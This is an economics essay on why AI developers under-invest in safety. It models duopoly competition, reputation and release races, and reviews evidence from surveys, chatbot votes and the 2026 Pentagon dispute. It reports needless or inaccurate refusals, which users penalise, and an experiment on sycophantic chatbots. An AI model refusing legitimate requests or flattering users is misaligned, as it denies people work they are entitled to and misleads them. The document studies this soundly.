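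Under some conditions, the group can get stuck at either a high or a low level of honesty. When most members are honest, a clean record earns trust, so opportunists behave well to protect theirs. When most members cheat, even those with clean records are distrusted, so opportunists gain little by behaving well. A follower in such a group would tend to match the leader, even a careless one.

A single bad episode can have permanent effects. Suppose cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period and all the opportunists cheat. Those who have spoiled their records have little reason to be honest later. New members start with clean records but face the same suspicion, so they cheat too. The suspicion therefore remains justified after the original offenders have left. Tirole's example suggests that a crackdown lasting only one period would not restore trust.

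Leading AI developers are less anonymous than the members of Tirole's group, because users know which company makes their chatbot. After a visible failure, a company's customers may even switch to its rival. Collective reputation matters more for practices that outsiders can hardly observe, such as how thoroughly a developer tests a system internally or how well it protects a model from theft.

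## What users' valuation of safety reputation changes

In most of the examples so far, one more unit of safety adds exactly 1 to a product's appeal. This number, the net demand for safety, has three parts:

w = φθ − κ

An informed user would pay θ for an extra unit of safety, but users on average perceive a share φ of that value, and the extra unit lowers the product's quality by κ. Let θ = 1.5 and κ = 0.5. If users perceive the whole improvement, the net gain in the product's appeal, w, is 1. If they perceive only 30% of it, the extra safety adds 0.45 to the product's appeal and subtracts 0.5, so neither firm invests, even though each unit of safety would make a user better off by 1. Firms invest only when φ exceeds κ/θ, which is one-third in this example.

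Just above this threshold, small changes in φ or κ have a large proportional effect on w. Raising φ from 0.5 to 1 doubles what users perceive but quadruples w, from 0.25 to 1. Better technology can raise w as much as better information can. With φ at 0.5, cutting κ from 0.5 to 0.2 increases w by the same amount as raising φ to 0.7. Research that reduces needless refusals can therefore increase safety spending even if users learn nothing new.

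If users can't perceive safety, the firms don't invest in it, even when it doesn't reduce capability. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) makes the same point about a firm that isn't liable for accidents. When buyers can't observe its safety, the firm spends nothing on it, and rational buyers expect this. When buyers can observe safety and bear all the harm, the firm provides the efficient level, whether it is a monopolist or has competitors. This efficiency result assumes that safety adds to the cost of each unit sold, as in the earlier case where safety costs rise with the number of users.

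### How the firms respond as demand for safety rises

The table varies w and keeps the other numbers as before (B = 0.7 and c = τ = 1).

| Net demand for safety w | Leader's share | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Average of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.500 |
| 1.8 | 100% | 1.800 | 0 | 0.900 |

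Average safety rises because an improvement now earns more for whichever firm makes it. The gap widens because each unit of safety now attracts more users, which makes the leader's head start more self-reinforcing.

As w rises, each of the follower's users will pay more for safety, but the follower has fewer users. The higher payment outweighs the loss of users until w reaches about 1.4, where the follower's safety peaks at 0.274. Beyond that, the loss of users outweighs the higher payment, and the follower's safety falls to 0.245 at w = 1.6.

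At w = 1.8, the investment rules from the earlier sections would give 1.1 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, and 92% of new users would choose the leader. But if the follower stays at 0.1, the leader can increase its profit from 1.08 to 1.14 by raising its safety to 1.8 and winning every new user. As in the earlier example where the leader wins everyone, it then collects the full value of additional safety instead of two-thirds of it. The follower then stops investing. Once w exceeds about 1.77, this outcome is the only equilibrium, so a strong enough demand for safety can tip the market to the leader.

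Neither firm has much reason to encourage that demand. When w is 0, the leader earns 0.761 and the follower 0.294. When w is 1, they earn 0.751 and 0.218, because both spend more on safety and the leader's extra revenue doesn't quite cover the cost. The leader earns more than it would at w = 0 only if w exceeds about 1.24. With θ = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, w can't reach that level, so neither firm would pay to inform users.

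### Reputation for safety that buyers can't inspect

Few users can examine a model's safety themselves, but they can stop buying from a company that has let them down. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when this threat is enough to stop a firm from cutting quality. They assume that no court enforces promises and that all buyers immediately hear about any cheating. A firm that sells at cost will still cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. The threat works only if buyers pay a premium above cost and the firm values the future premiums more than the one-time gain from cutting quality.

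In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) shows that if buyers discover quality after one period, the premium must equal the interest rate times the cost saved by cheating. For example, if a careful AI assistant costs 10 a month per user to provide, a careless one costs 6, and interest is 1% a month, a premium of 0.04 is enough to keep the company careful.

The premium is much higher when accidents are rare. Shapiro's formula divides it by the chance that buyers observe true quality in each period. If carelessness has a 1 in 100 chance of coming to light each month, the premium rises to 4 and the price to 14. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium is 40 and the price is 50, which few users may be willing to pay. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase.

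Reputation works better for faults that users often notice, such as code that doesn't run. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) shows that reputation can help even when customers judge quality imperfectly after using a product. Better firms have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones.

Fast turnover of AI models is another difficulty. A developer may replace a model before its rare failures appear, and one model's record is imperfect evidence about the next. Users may also forgive a company when it releases something new. In the example with costs of 10 and 6, suppose that users always notice carelessness after a month but return three months later. The premium must then be about 1.36, more than thirty times as large as when they leave for good.

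A company's incentive to maintain quality also depends on how long it expects to keep selling and how much it expects demand to grow. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can guarantee quality if everyone knows when a firm will stop selling. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers know this and won't pay a premium then, which gives the firm a reason to cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first period. This doesn't happen when the end date is uncertain, but an AI developer that expects one company to win the race within a few years still has less reason to protect its later subscription income. A firm that expects demand to rise, as the leading AI developers do, has more future profit at stake and so needs a smaller premium to maintain quality.

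Network effects can weaken a follower's incentive to protect its reputation by reducing the profit it would lose if it were caught cheating. In the earlier example with a quality lead of 0.9, raising the network effect from 1 to 1.5 cuts the leader's profit by about a quarter and the follower's by more than four-fifths. If exposure would end all of a firm's future profits, a much smaller gain would now be enough to make the follower cheat. The worked duopoly omits this effect because it assumes that users perceive the same share of a safety improvement whichever firm makes it.

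Reputation also requires buyers to know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't identify the producer of a bad product, the loss of future sales falls on the whole industry. When a travel agency's chatbot gives harmful advice, the customer may blame the agency, and the agency may blame the model it rents or the way its own staff set it up. If the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, the company responsible may lose no sales even when it is clearly at fault.

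### Prices, disclosure and certificates

Buyers might be able to infer safety from a product's price. In Daughety and Reinganum (2015), *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a firm knows whether its product is safe, but its customers don't. If the firm bears little liability, a safer product costs more per unit to supply. The safe firm then earns less per sale at any given price, so it loses less when a high price drives buyers away. It can set a price so high that the unsafe firm wouldn't copy it. If liability is heavy, the safe product costs less to supply once expected compensation is included, and a low price signals safety instead.

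Price can't signal safety if safety leaves the cost per unit unchanged, because an unsafe firm then gains just as much from any price as a safe one. Much AI safety work, including training and testing before release, doesn't affect that cost. Price could still signal safeguards that raise the cost of each answer, such as a second model that checks it.

The firm can instead pay an independent party to verify its safety. In the classic theory of disclosure, firms do this voluntarily if verification is free and customers are suspicious enough. The safest firm reveals its safety to stand out, then the next safest does so to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until customers can infer that a firm that stays silent is the least safe. But Daughety and Reinganum find that a safe firm has less incentive to disclose when customers are naive optimists, who assume that a product is safe unless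 told otherwise, and more when they are naive pessimists. Audits are therefore less worthwhile when users assume that every well-known chatbot is safe.

Even a truthful certificate has little effect if buyers can't understand it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, put this problem into a duopoly that closely resembles the worked one. A credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. Each of two AI firms chooses between an ordinary model and a more reliable but slower one. A firm with the reliable model can buy certification, and then both set prices. The reliable model's advantage in appeal is

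λv − ℓ

where λ is the share of users who understand its reliability, v is what reliability is worth to them, and ℓ is the inconvenience of a slower product. This has the same form as φθ − κ, and certification works by raising λ.

In one example market, the taste cost is 1, reliability is worth 1 to each user, slowness reduces each user's benefit by 0.1, and serving a user costs the firm an extra 0.1. Only 20% of users understand reliability without a certificate, and certification is so expensive that a reliable firm would raise this share to just 23%. According to Zhang and colleagues' formulas, neither firm develops the reliable model if the fixed cost of doing so is above about 0.01, but society would benefit from having one reliable firm at any fixed cost up to about 0.40. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If all users understood reliability, a firm would be willing to pay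 up to 0.30 to develop the model.

Certificates for AI have weaknesses besides buyers misunderstanding them. A test that runs a model a thousand times will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. Results for one version may not apply to the next. And if a certificate shows that a product protects outsiders, buyers may understand this and still not pay for that protection.

### Users who can tell good oversight from bad

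Users don't have to judge an AI system themselves if they can rely on someone who does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best strategy. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators, who could be private auditors, decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners.

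In one numerical example, a regulator receives 4 when users adopt AI, and enforcement costs it at least 0.5. The regulator therefore does better by not enforcing safety, whatever the others do, and this behaviour spreads. Developers then skip safety, which saves them 0.5, and users adopt AI only if even an unsafe system is useful to them. Harsher fines don't help, because regulators don't impose them.

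The outcome can change if users know each regulator's record and refuse AI overseen by regulators with bad records. A regulator that cuts corners then gets nothing, while one that enforces the rules keeps 3.5 when developers comply. Under enforcement, a developer earns 3.5 from a safe system and 2.5 from an unsafe one, after a fine of 1.5. User trust, enforcement and safe development can then support each other.

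Discerning users can't ensure good oversight if enforcement is too expensive. When enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses money by enforcing the rules even if everyone adopts AI, so it doesn't enforce them. Users who insist on good oversight then don't adopt AI, which makes them worse off if an unsafe system would still have been useful to them.

Alalawi and colleagues also consider rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators relax because they have nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returns.

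Users in this model can't choose between AI systems, so it can't show whether a careful developer would win customers from a careless one. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture the race between companies. In the worked duopoly, a trustworthy overseer would raise φ for both firms, but only if users could tell that the overseer was trustworthy. That is difficult too when accidents are rare, because an auditor who approves everything can have a clean record for years.

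### Everyday failures and catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition gives AI developers strong incentives to prevent everyday failures but weak ones to prevent catastrophes. False answers make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. A company can't count on a comparable advantage from preventing a rare disaster. A start-up that is losing money is also more likely to fail from growing too slowly than from causing a disaster.

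The article's author, who works for a company that insures AI, favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on this. The evidence for that argument is weaker. In a survey the article cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should be prioritised "much more" when the examples included work on biased AI decisions, which the article takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey shows what researchers think is important, but not that competition caused the neglect.

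The argument combines two differences between accidents, how often they happen and whom they hurt. In the worked duopoly, frequency mostly affects φ, because users learn about common failures from experience. Who gets hurt determines how the benefit of safety divides between users (θ) and outsiders (H). At its own market share, each firm provides this fraction of the socially optimal level of safety:

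(2/3)(φθ − κ)/(θ + H − κ)

If φθ is less than κ, the developer provides no safety. All the values in the table are assumptions. In every row, one unit of safety is worth 2 before subtracting its capability cost.

| Type of failure | θ | H | φ | Fraction of optimum if κ = 0.2 | If κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, hurts users (wrong answers) | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 52% | 53% |
| Rare, hurts users (an agent deletes a company's records) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 7% | 13% |
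| Frequent, hurts outsiders (copying protected work) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 5% |
| Rare, hurts outsiders (help with a major cyberattack) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 1% |

The results support the article's argument, but the incentive weakens because users can't easily see protection against deleted records, not because of the size of a disaster. If users could see that protection as clearly as they see wrong answers, firms would invest as much in preventing deletions as in preventing wrong answers. In practice, people often treat very small probabilities as zero, although a vivid accident can make them overestimate the risk.

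Better information can therefore greatly reduce rare harm to users but can do little to reduce harm to outsiders. In the last row, safety would rise to only 7% of the optimum even if users were perfectly informed and safety did not reduce capability. If outsiders gained 99 times as much as users, safety would reach less than 1% of the optimum.

When the same work protects both users and outsiders, as securing agents against hijackers does, demand from users helps fund it. The outcome is worse when preventing everyday failures and preventing catastrophes require different work from the same limited group of researchers. If the cost depends only on the total amount of work, a firm assigns all its researchers to whichever kind users reward more, even if the difference is small. If users reward preventing everyday failures more, having more users would lead the firm to hire more researchers,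 but it would still assign none of them to preventing catastrophes.

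## Evidence on how much users care about safety

A developer gains users by investing in safety only if the value users perceive (φθ) exceeds the capability they lose (κ). Researchers have measured parts of this comparison separately. Votes on chatbot answers help estimate κ, choice experiments give rough monetary estimates of θ, and surveys and scandals give some idea of φ.

### What refusals cost a developer

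Much of the evidence on κ comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people type a request, receive answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. They learn the models' names only after voting, so a company's reputation can't affect the result.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, according to whether the model refused and why, then trained a classifier on them to label the rest.

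| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Raises an ethical concern but attempts the task | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Mentions a technical limit but attempts the task | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refuses for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refuses for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters prefer an ethical refusal to a normal answer only 4% of the time. They don't seem to mind an ethical warning if the model then does what they asked.

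Each refusal makes a model much less likely to win a comparison, but refusals are rare, so a model that gives ethical refusals at the average rate loses less than one percentage point from its overall win rate. This part of κ is therefore small for a typical user, but it could be large for a biologist whose ordinary questions keep setting off a filter.

Users' reactions to a refusal also depend on the request and on how the model refuses. Pasch found a smaller penalty when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that users reacted much less negatively when a model gave general information without actionable details than when it refused outright.

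However, that compromise may not be safe. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biological research requests and found that nine sometimes partly complied with requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It is not yet known whether those partial answers would help someone cause harm. The test also showed that a model can refuse more often than others and still be worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Part of what users dislike about refusals therefore comes from inaccurate filters.

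Safety measures that slow a model down or make it sound unsure also make it less appealing to users. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) also used LMArena votes and found that people strongly dislike tentative answers. When models score equally on standard tests, people tend to prefer those that don't reason at length before answering, which Caoui attributes to the wait.

These votes are weak evidence about φθ. A voter who compares two answers can't see whether one company protects private data better or tests its models more carefully. And when a model refuses to help with something harmful, it often protects someone other than the voter.

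### Lenient rivals and risky requests

If users dislike refusals, a weaker developer can attract some of them by refusing less. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, study these preferences with a discrete choice model, a statistical method that infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product. In their model, users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which AI model will give the best answer, allowing for the chance of a refusal.

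Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often. This lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests, which makes the market less concentrated. A rule that imposed the same moderation policy on every model could therefore shift market share to proprietary models and make the market more concentrated.

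A simplified version of the worked duopoly shows how this can happen. Suppose both products are free, there is no network effect, users choose afresh for each request, and τ = 1. The leader's better quality gives it an advantage of 0.4, so it wins 70% of ordinary requests. One request in five is risky. The leader's refusals make it 0.8 less attractive for those requests, so it wins only 30% of them, and its overall share is 62%. If a regulator makes the follower refuse the same requests, the leader's share returns to 70%.

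The same thing happens if both firms are equally lenient, so uniform rules favour the better product whether they are strict or loose. Kireyev and Vitorino describe the regulator's choice as an efficient frontier, the set of policies that can't be made safer without making the market more concentrated.

Their results give a follower a commercial reason to be less safe than the leader, even without the looser reputational standard that Jagadeesan and colleagues assume for new companies. But the results apply to people trying out chatbots on a free website. A bank choosing a model to talk to its customers might prefer one that refuses more requests.

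### What users would pay

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates how much users would pay for privacy, which is one part of safety for users. Zou, who works at Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. In each of six questions, respondents chose one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in how the company treated users' conversations.

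Zou varied the price and the other features independently, so their effects can be compared. If human review deters people from choosing a plan as much as an $11 price rise does, avoiding that review is worth $11 to them.

| Feature to avoid | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| People reviewing conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training the model on conversations | $2.97 |

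Users value privacy more for more sensitive tasks. They value avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that aren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

Of the practices ranked, users would pay most to avoid human review, but human reviewers can help developers investigate misuse. Human review can therefore be a safety measure, and in the worked duopoly it would add to κ.

The experiment told people how each plan would treat their data, so it measures θ for informed users. But about 60% of the respondents didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. If the other 40% were right, φ is 0.4, and the average user perceives about $1.19 of the $2.97 that a promise not to train on conversations is worth.

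Hypothetical choices can also overstate what people would pay. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Similarly, in a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 71% of American adults said that AI would make their personal data less secure, while 49% used chatbots.

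Zou argues that ignorance, more than indifference, keeps people from protecting their privacy. People who knew their assistant's training policy used an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of privacy concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. But people who care most about privacy may also be the most likely to look up the policy, so informing everyone might have a smaller effect.

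A more trusted assistant doesn't necessarily have a larger market share. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, but far more people used ChatGPT as their main assistant. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and didn't use it. Using Claude may increase trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. If use does increase trust, a safer follower has trouble winning new users because they can't appreciate the difference in safety until they have switched.

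*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot without knowing which model it was, then said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. The researchers carried out some of these choices, so the answers could have consequences. Making the chatbot more sycophantic, or readier to flatter and agree, reduced the share who wanted it again by 1.5 percentage points, while using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised it by 5.6 points. Users seem to slightly dislike sycophancy but care more about model quality.

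Caoui's estimates also suggest that capability matters more to users than most safety features do. Between July 2024 and July 2025, better chatbots raised the average user's benefit by $37 to $53 a month, and greater intelligence accounted for 61% of this, or roughly $23 to $32. That is at least twice the value of avoiding human review in Zou's experiment. The comparison is rough because Caoui estimates the value of improvements across all available chatbots, whereas Zou estimates the value of one feature of one plan.

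### The Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models on the terms offered because it feared the models could be used to spy on Americans or power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. The news gave the public an unusually clear contrast between the companies.

According to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled in one day, on Saturday 28 February. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 60% over the two days.

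But few of ChatGPT's users left. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, yet were only 2% lower than a week before. Claude's daily US users rose by about 27% in three days. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if the ratio was similar in the United States, Claude's gain equalled less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users there.

Edison Research surveys reported by PPC Land (2026) cover a longer period. The table shows the share of American adults who said they had used each chatbot in the past week.

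| Chatbot | 5–9 February 2026 | 14–18 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI chatbot | 52% | 65% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini | 25% | 38% |
| Copilot | 14% | 17% |
| Claude | 4% | 9% |
| Grok | 7% | 6% |

Claude's share more than doubled, but ChatGPT also gained users, and Gemini, which wasn't part of the dispute, gained the most. Surveys by Epoch AI, a research group, found a smaller rise for Claude, from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The first survey came after the Pentagon deal, so it could have missed an earlier jump. Epoch AI also cautions that the rise can't be attributed to any particular event.

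Several other things happened at about the same time. The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026) describes a boycott of ChatGPT that began in early February over political donations by OpenAI's president and the use of OpenAI's technology by US immigration authorities. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl that month, and Edison Research attributes part of a jump in awareness of Claude to the ads. Anthropic had also recently let users import memories from rival assistants, which lowers switching costs. Similarweb, an analytics firm quoted in Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*, warned that the political dispute might not explain all of Claude's growth.

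The backlash may have mattered more to OpenAI than the number of lost users suggests. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Altman said the company was working with the Pentagon to make clear that its AI should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Criticism from the public and the press may have influenced this response as much as the risk of losing customers.

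The users who left were reacting to a company's willingness to accept certain military uses, not to accidents or bad answers. Some people will therefore change products over harm to others, even though such harm has no effect on demand in the worked duopoly. However, this was a simple and highly publicised choice between two companies, and differences in how carefully developers test their models rarely get such attention.

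### Business and government customers

The same decision cost Anthropic some business. The US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defence contractors to certify that they don't use its models in Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026). The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the head of Anthropic's public-sector business expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue. Anthropic's lawyer said in court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company, and that a financial firm had paused talks over a $50 million contract (ArcaMax).

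Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the damage because it was suing to overturn the designation, and most of the losses were forecasts. The $150 million was less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, but its chief financial officer estimated that the total harm to 2026 revenue could reach billions of dollars.

For the Pentagon, Anthropic's restrictions made the product less useful, so w was negative. The contractors' reaction is harder to interpret, because they may have liked the restrictions and still avoided Claude to protect their government contracts. A large customer can therefore cause a developer to lose sales over its safety restrictions, even among buyers who value safety.

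Other businesses kept moving to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. In April 2026, 34.4% of Ramp's customers used Anthropic's products and 32.3% used OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had been ahead.

*Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) notes that Anthropic's share had quadrupled over the previous year. Steady growth at that rate would have taken it from about 27% to 34% between February and April even without the dispute. Claude's popularity with programmers is a more obvious explanation for the growth than Anthropic's position on safety. The Ramp figures show that a company with a reputation for caution can grow rapidly, but not that the reputation caused the growth.

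### Harm to strangers and rare accidents

In early 2026, xAI faced a scandal because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Since some users wanted the images, the scandal is a stronger test of whether users punish harm to outsiders.

Grok was the only chatbot in the Edison surveys whose share fell between February and May. But the fall, from 7% to 6%, is well within the margin of error, and both surveys took place after the scandal began, so they can't show how many users left at the start. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in February that 8% of American adults used Grok at least occasionally, compared with 6% for Claude. Grok had therefore kept a substantial audience, though it might have grown faster without the scandal. Its connection to the social network X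 could also have kept people using it despite their disapproval.

Airlines offer a longer record of how customers react to accidents. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal accidents on US airlines between 1960 and 1985 in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). An airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average after an accident, much less than the accident's total cost to society. They found that accidents had little or no effect on demand before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak evidence that accidents reduced demand after deregulation.

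Passengers may still have cared about safety. One crash reveals little about whether an airline is more dangerous than its competitors, and passengers may have trusted federal safety rules to keep every airline acceptably safe. AI users who trust all well-known developers might react the same way to a single accident. They would have more reason to leave a developer if a failure revealed that it had been unusually careless.

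### Which users reward safety

Users with something of their own at stake are the most willing to pay for protection. In Zou's experiment, the most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at almost $7, more than twice the average value users placed on avoiding training. These users would reward a developer for preventing leaks, especially if it could prove it. There is much less evidence that users reward a developer for protecting strangers when that protection stops the users from getting what they asked for. The Pentagon dispute is a partial exception, because people could express disapproval by leaving ChatGPT without giving up chatbots altogether.

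Users who already have an alternative may also react more. YipitData, a market-data firm, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. The period includes the Pentagon dispute, but people with two subscriptions have an obvious reason to cancel one regardless. They also made up less than 6% of the subscribers in the comparison, so even a strong reaction from them would have cost OpenAI little revenue.

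## When safety takes time and the first to release gains users

The duopoly example has so far taken the leader's head start as given. A developer usually has to release first to get one, and some safety work delays a release. A three-month trial with a small group of users causes a delay, for example, though hiring more testers may not.

### What the lead is worth

With the usual numbers, the leader earns 0.751 after paying for safety and the follower earns 0.218, so being the leader is worth 0.533. In general, the leader's revenue exceeds the follower's by 2A/3. The leader's higher spending on safety takes back a fraction w²/(9τc) of this, which is one-ninth here. The value of leading is therefore

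(2A/3)(1 − w²/(9τc))

The leader spends 0.094 on safety, less than a fifth of this prize. A developer may therefore give up a lot of safety for a better chance of winning the lead.

Suppose two equal firms must fix their safety levels before either knows which will release first, and the first to release gets the usual head start, B = 0.7. If the firms choose the same level of safety, the winner earns 2B/3, or 0.467, more than the loser. Let g be the amount by which each extra unit of safety lowers a firm's chance of releasing first. One more unit of safety then brings in w/3 on average, because the firm expects to serve half of the users. But the unit costs c·s to provide, and the delay costs the firm g·2B/3 in expected profit. Each firm therefore chooses

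s = (w − 2gB)/(3c)

If safety causes no delay, g is zero and each firm chooses 0.333 units of safety, the same as the average in the earlier examples. If an extra 0.1 units of safety lowers a firm's chance of releasing first by 3.6 percentage points, each firm chooses about 0.165 units, half as much. If that effect is twice as large, neither firm invests in safety.

When both firms halve their safety, each still has an even chance of releasing first, so neither gains an advantage. Together they spend 0.084 less on safety and charge the same prices, so neither has a financial reason to want the race to stop. Users lose safety worth 0.168 to them.

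A firm with a secure lead still invests more in safety than its rival. The prospect of gaining users by releasing first discourages safety investment only while firms are competing for the lead, so its effect depends on how often that competition restarts. If users stay put for years, the leader has a long period in which it benefits from investing in safety. But if every new model gives users a reason to reconsider, as Anthropic's rise among business customers suggests, the leader risks losing its position each time it delays a release.

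### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues study the choice between releasing a technology immediately and testing it first. The firms in their model choose when to release, not how much to spend on safety. This isolates the time pressure that the worked duopoly leaves out.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with the whole market earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe technology. An unsafe technology causes an accident as soon as the firm releases it. The firm then withdraws the product, and it loses L (here a loss, not the leader) if it had the whole market. A firm with only part of the market earns or loses in proportion to its share.

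In the first period, each firm either releases its technology or tests it. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches an unsafe technology with probability β. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one firm releases first and its technology is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other joins in the second period. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

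The firms' risks may also be related. Many AI systems use similar methods or build on the same few models, so they may have the same flaws. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two risks are independent and 1 if the technologies are always both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

μ_SS = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

The model is simplest when tests are perfect (β = 1). A firm that releases without testing and has the market to itself expects to earn, in the first period,

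E_s = (1 − λ) − λL

Choi and colleagues focus on the case where E_s is negative, so an untested release loses money on average. Since a perfect test reveals everything a release would, the firms' joint profit is then highest if both wait.

Each firm also has the second period to think about. Suppose its rival waits. By releasing early, the firm gets the whole market in the first period, which is worth E_s. If both technologies turn out to be safe, it then has a share k of the market in the second period instead of one half. If its own technology is the only safe one, it gets the whole second-period market whether it released early or not. Having been first is therefore worth

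E_p = δ·μ_SS·(k − 1/2)

and the firm releases early if E_s + E_p is positive.

If the rival releases early, a firm that does the same bears only half of the expected loss, because the two firms split the market. It also gets half of the second-period market instead of 1 − k when both technologies are safe, which is again worth E_p. The firm therefore releases early if E_s/2 + E_p is positive. This condition is easier to meet than the one for releasing early alone, so a firm is more willing to release early when it expects its rival to do so.

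Let λ = 0.5, L = 1.2, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Then E_s is −0.1 and μ_SS is 0.375. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

| First mover's share k | Value of being first, E_p | Both wait | It alone releases early | It alone waits | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.038 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.263 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| 0.8 | 0.113 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.263 |

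Whatever the other firm does, each firm does better by waiting if the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and by releasing early if the first mover keeps 80%. In the 80% case, each firm earns 0.263, when it could have earned 0.313 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

At 70%, there are two equilibria: both firms wait, or both release early. Each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues describe the bad outcome, in which both release early, as a race driven by the fear of missing out. Neither firm wants this race, but a rumour that one of them is about to release could start it.

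With perfect tests, waiting would prevent every accident. If both firms release early, there is a 62.5% chance that at least one product is unsafe.

Similar technologies make a race more likely. When k is 0.8 and the risks are independent, E_p is 0.075, so the firms could still settle on waiting. Once ρ exceeds one-third, early release is the better choice whatever the rival does. Releasing first gives a firm an advantage only over a rival whose product also works, and a firm with a working product will probably face such a rival if the technologies are alike. Each firm's own technology is unsafe half the time whether or not the risks are independent, so the change comes entirely from the firms' behaviour.

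The worked duopoly gives some idea of which row of the table is realistic. Its leader wins 65% of new users, which would put the firms in the range where the fear of missing out determines whether they race. But the leader also charges more than the follower, so it earns about 78% of their combined profit. Profit share is the better guide to k because firms care about profit, and 78% is just high enough to make the race certain with these numbers. The comparison is rough because Choi and colleagues leave price competition out of their main model. In one of the cases they examine, a race occurs under a wider range of conditions when competition reduces profits slightly.

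### Waiting for the rival to go first

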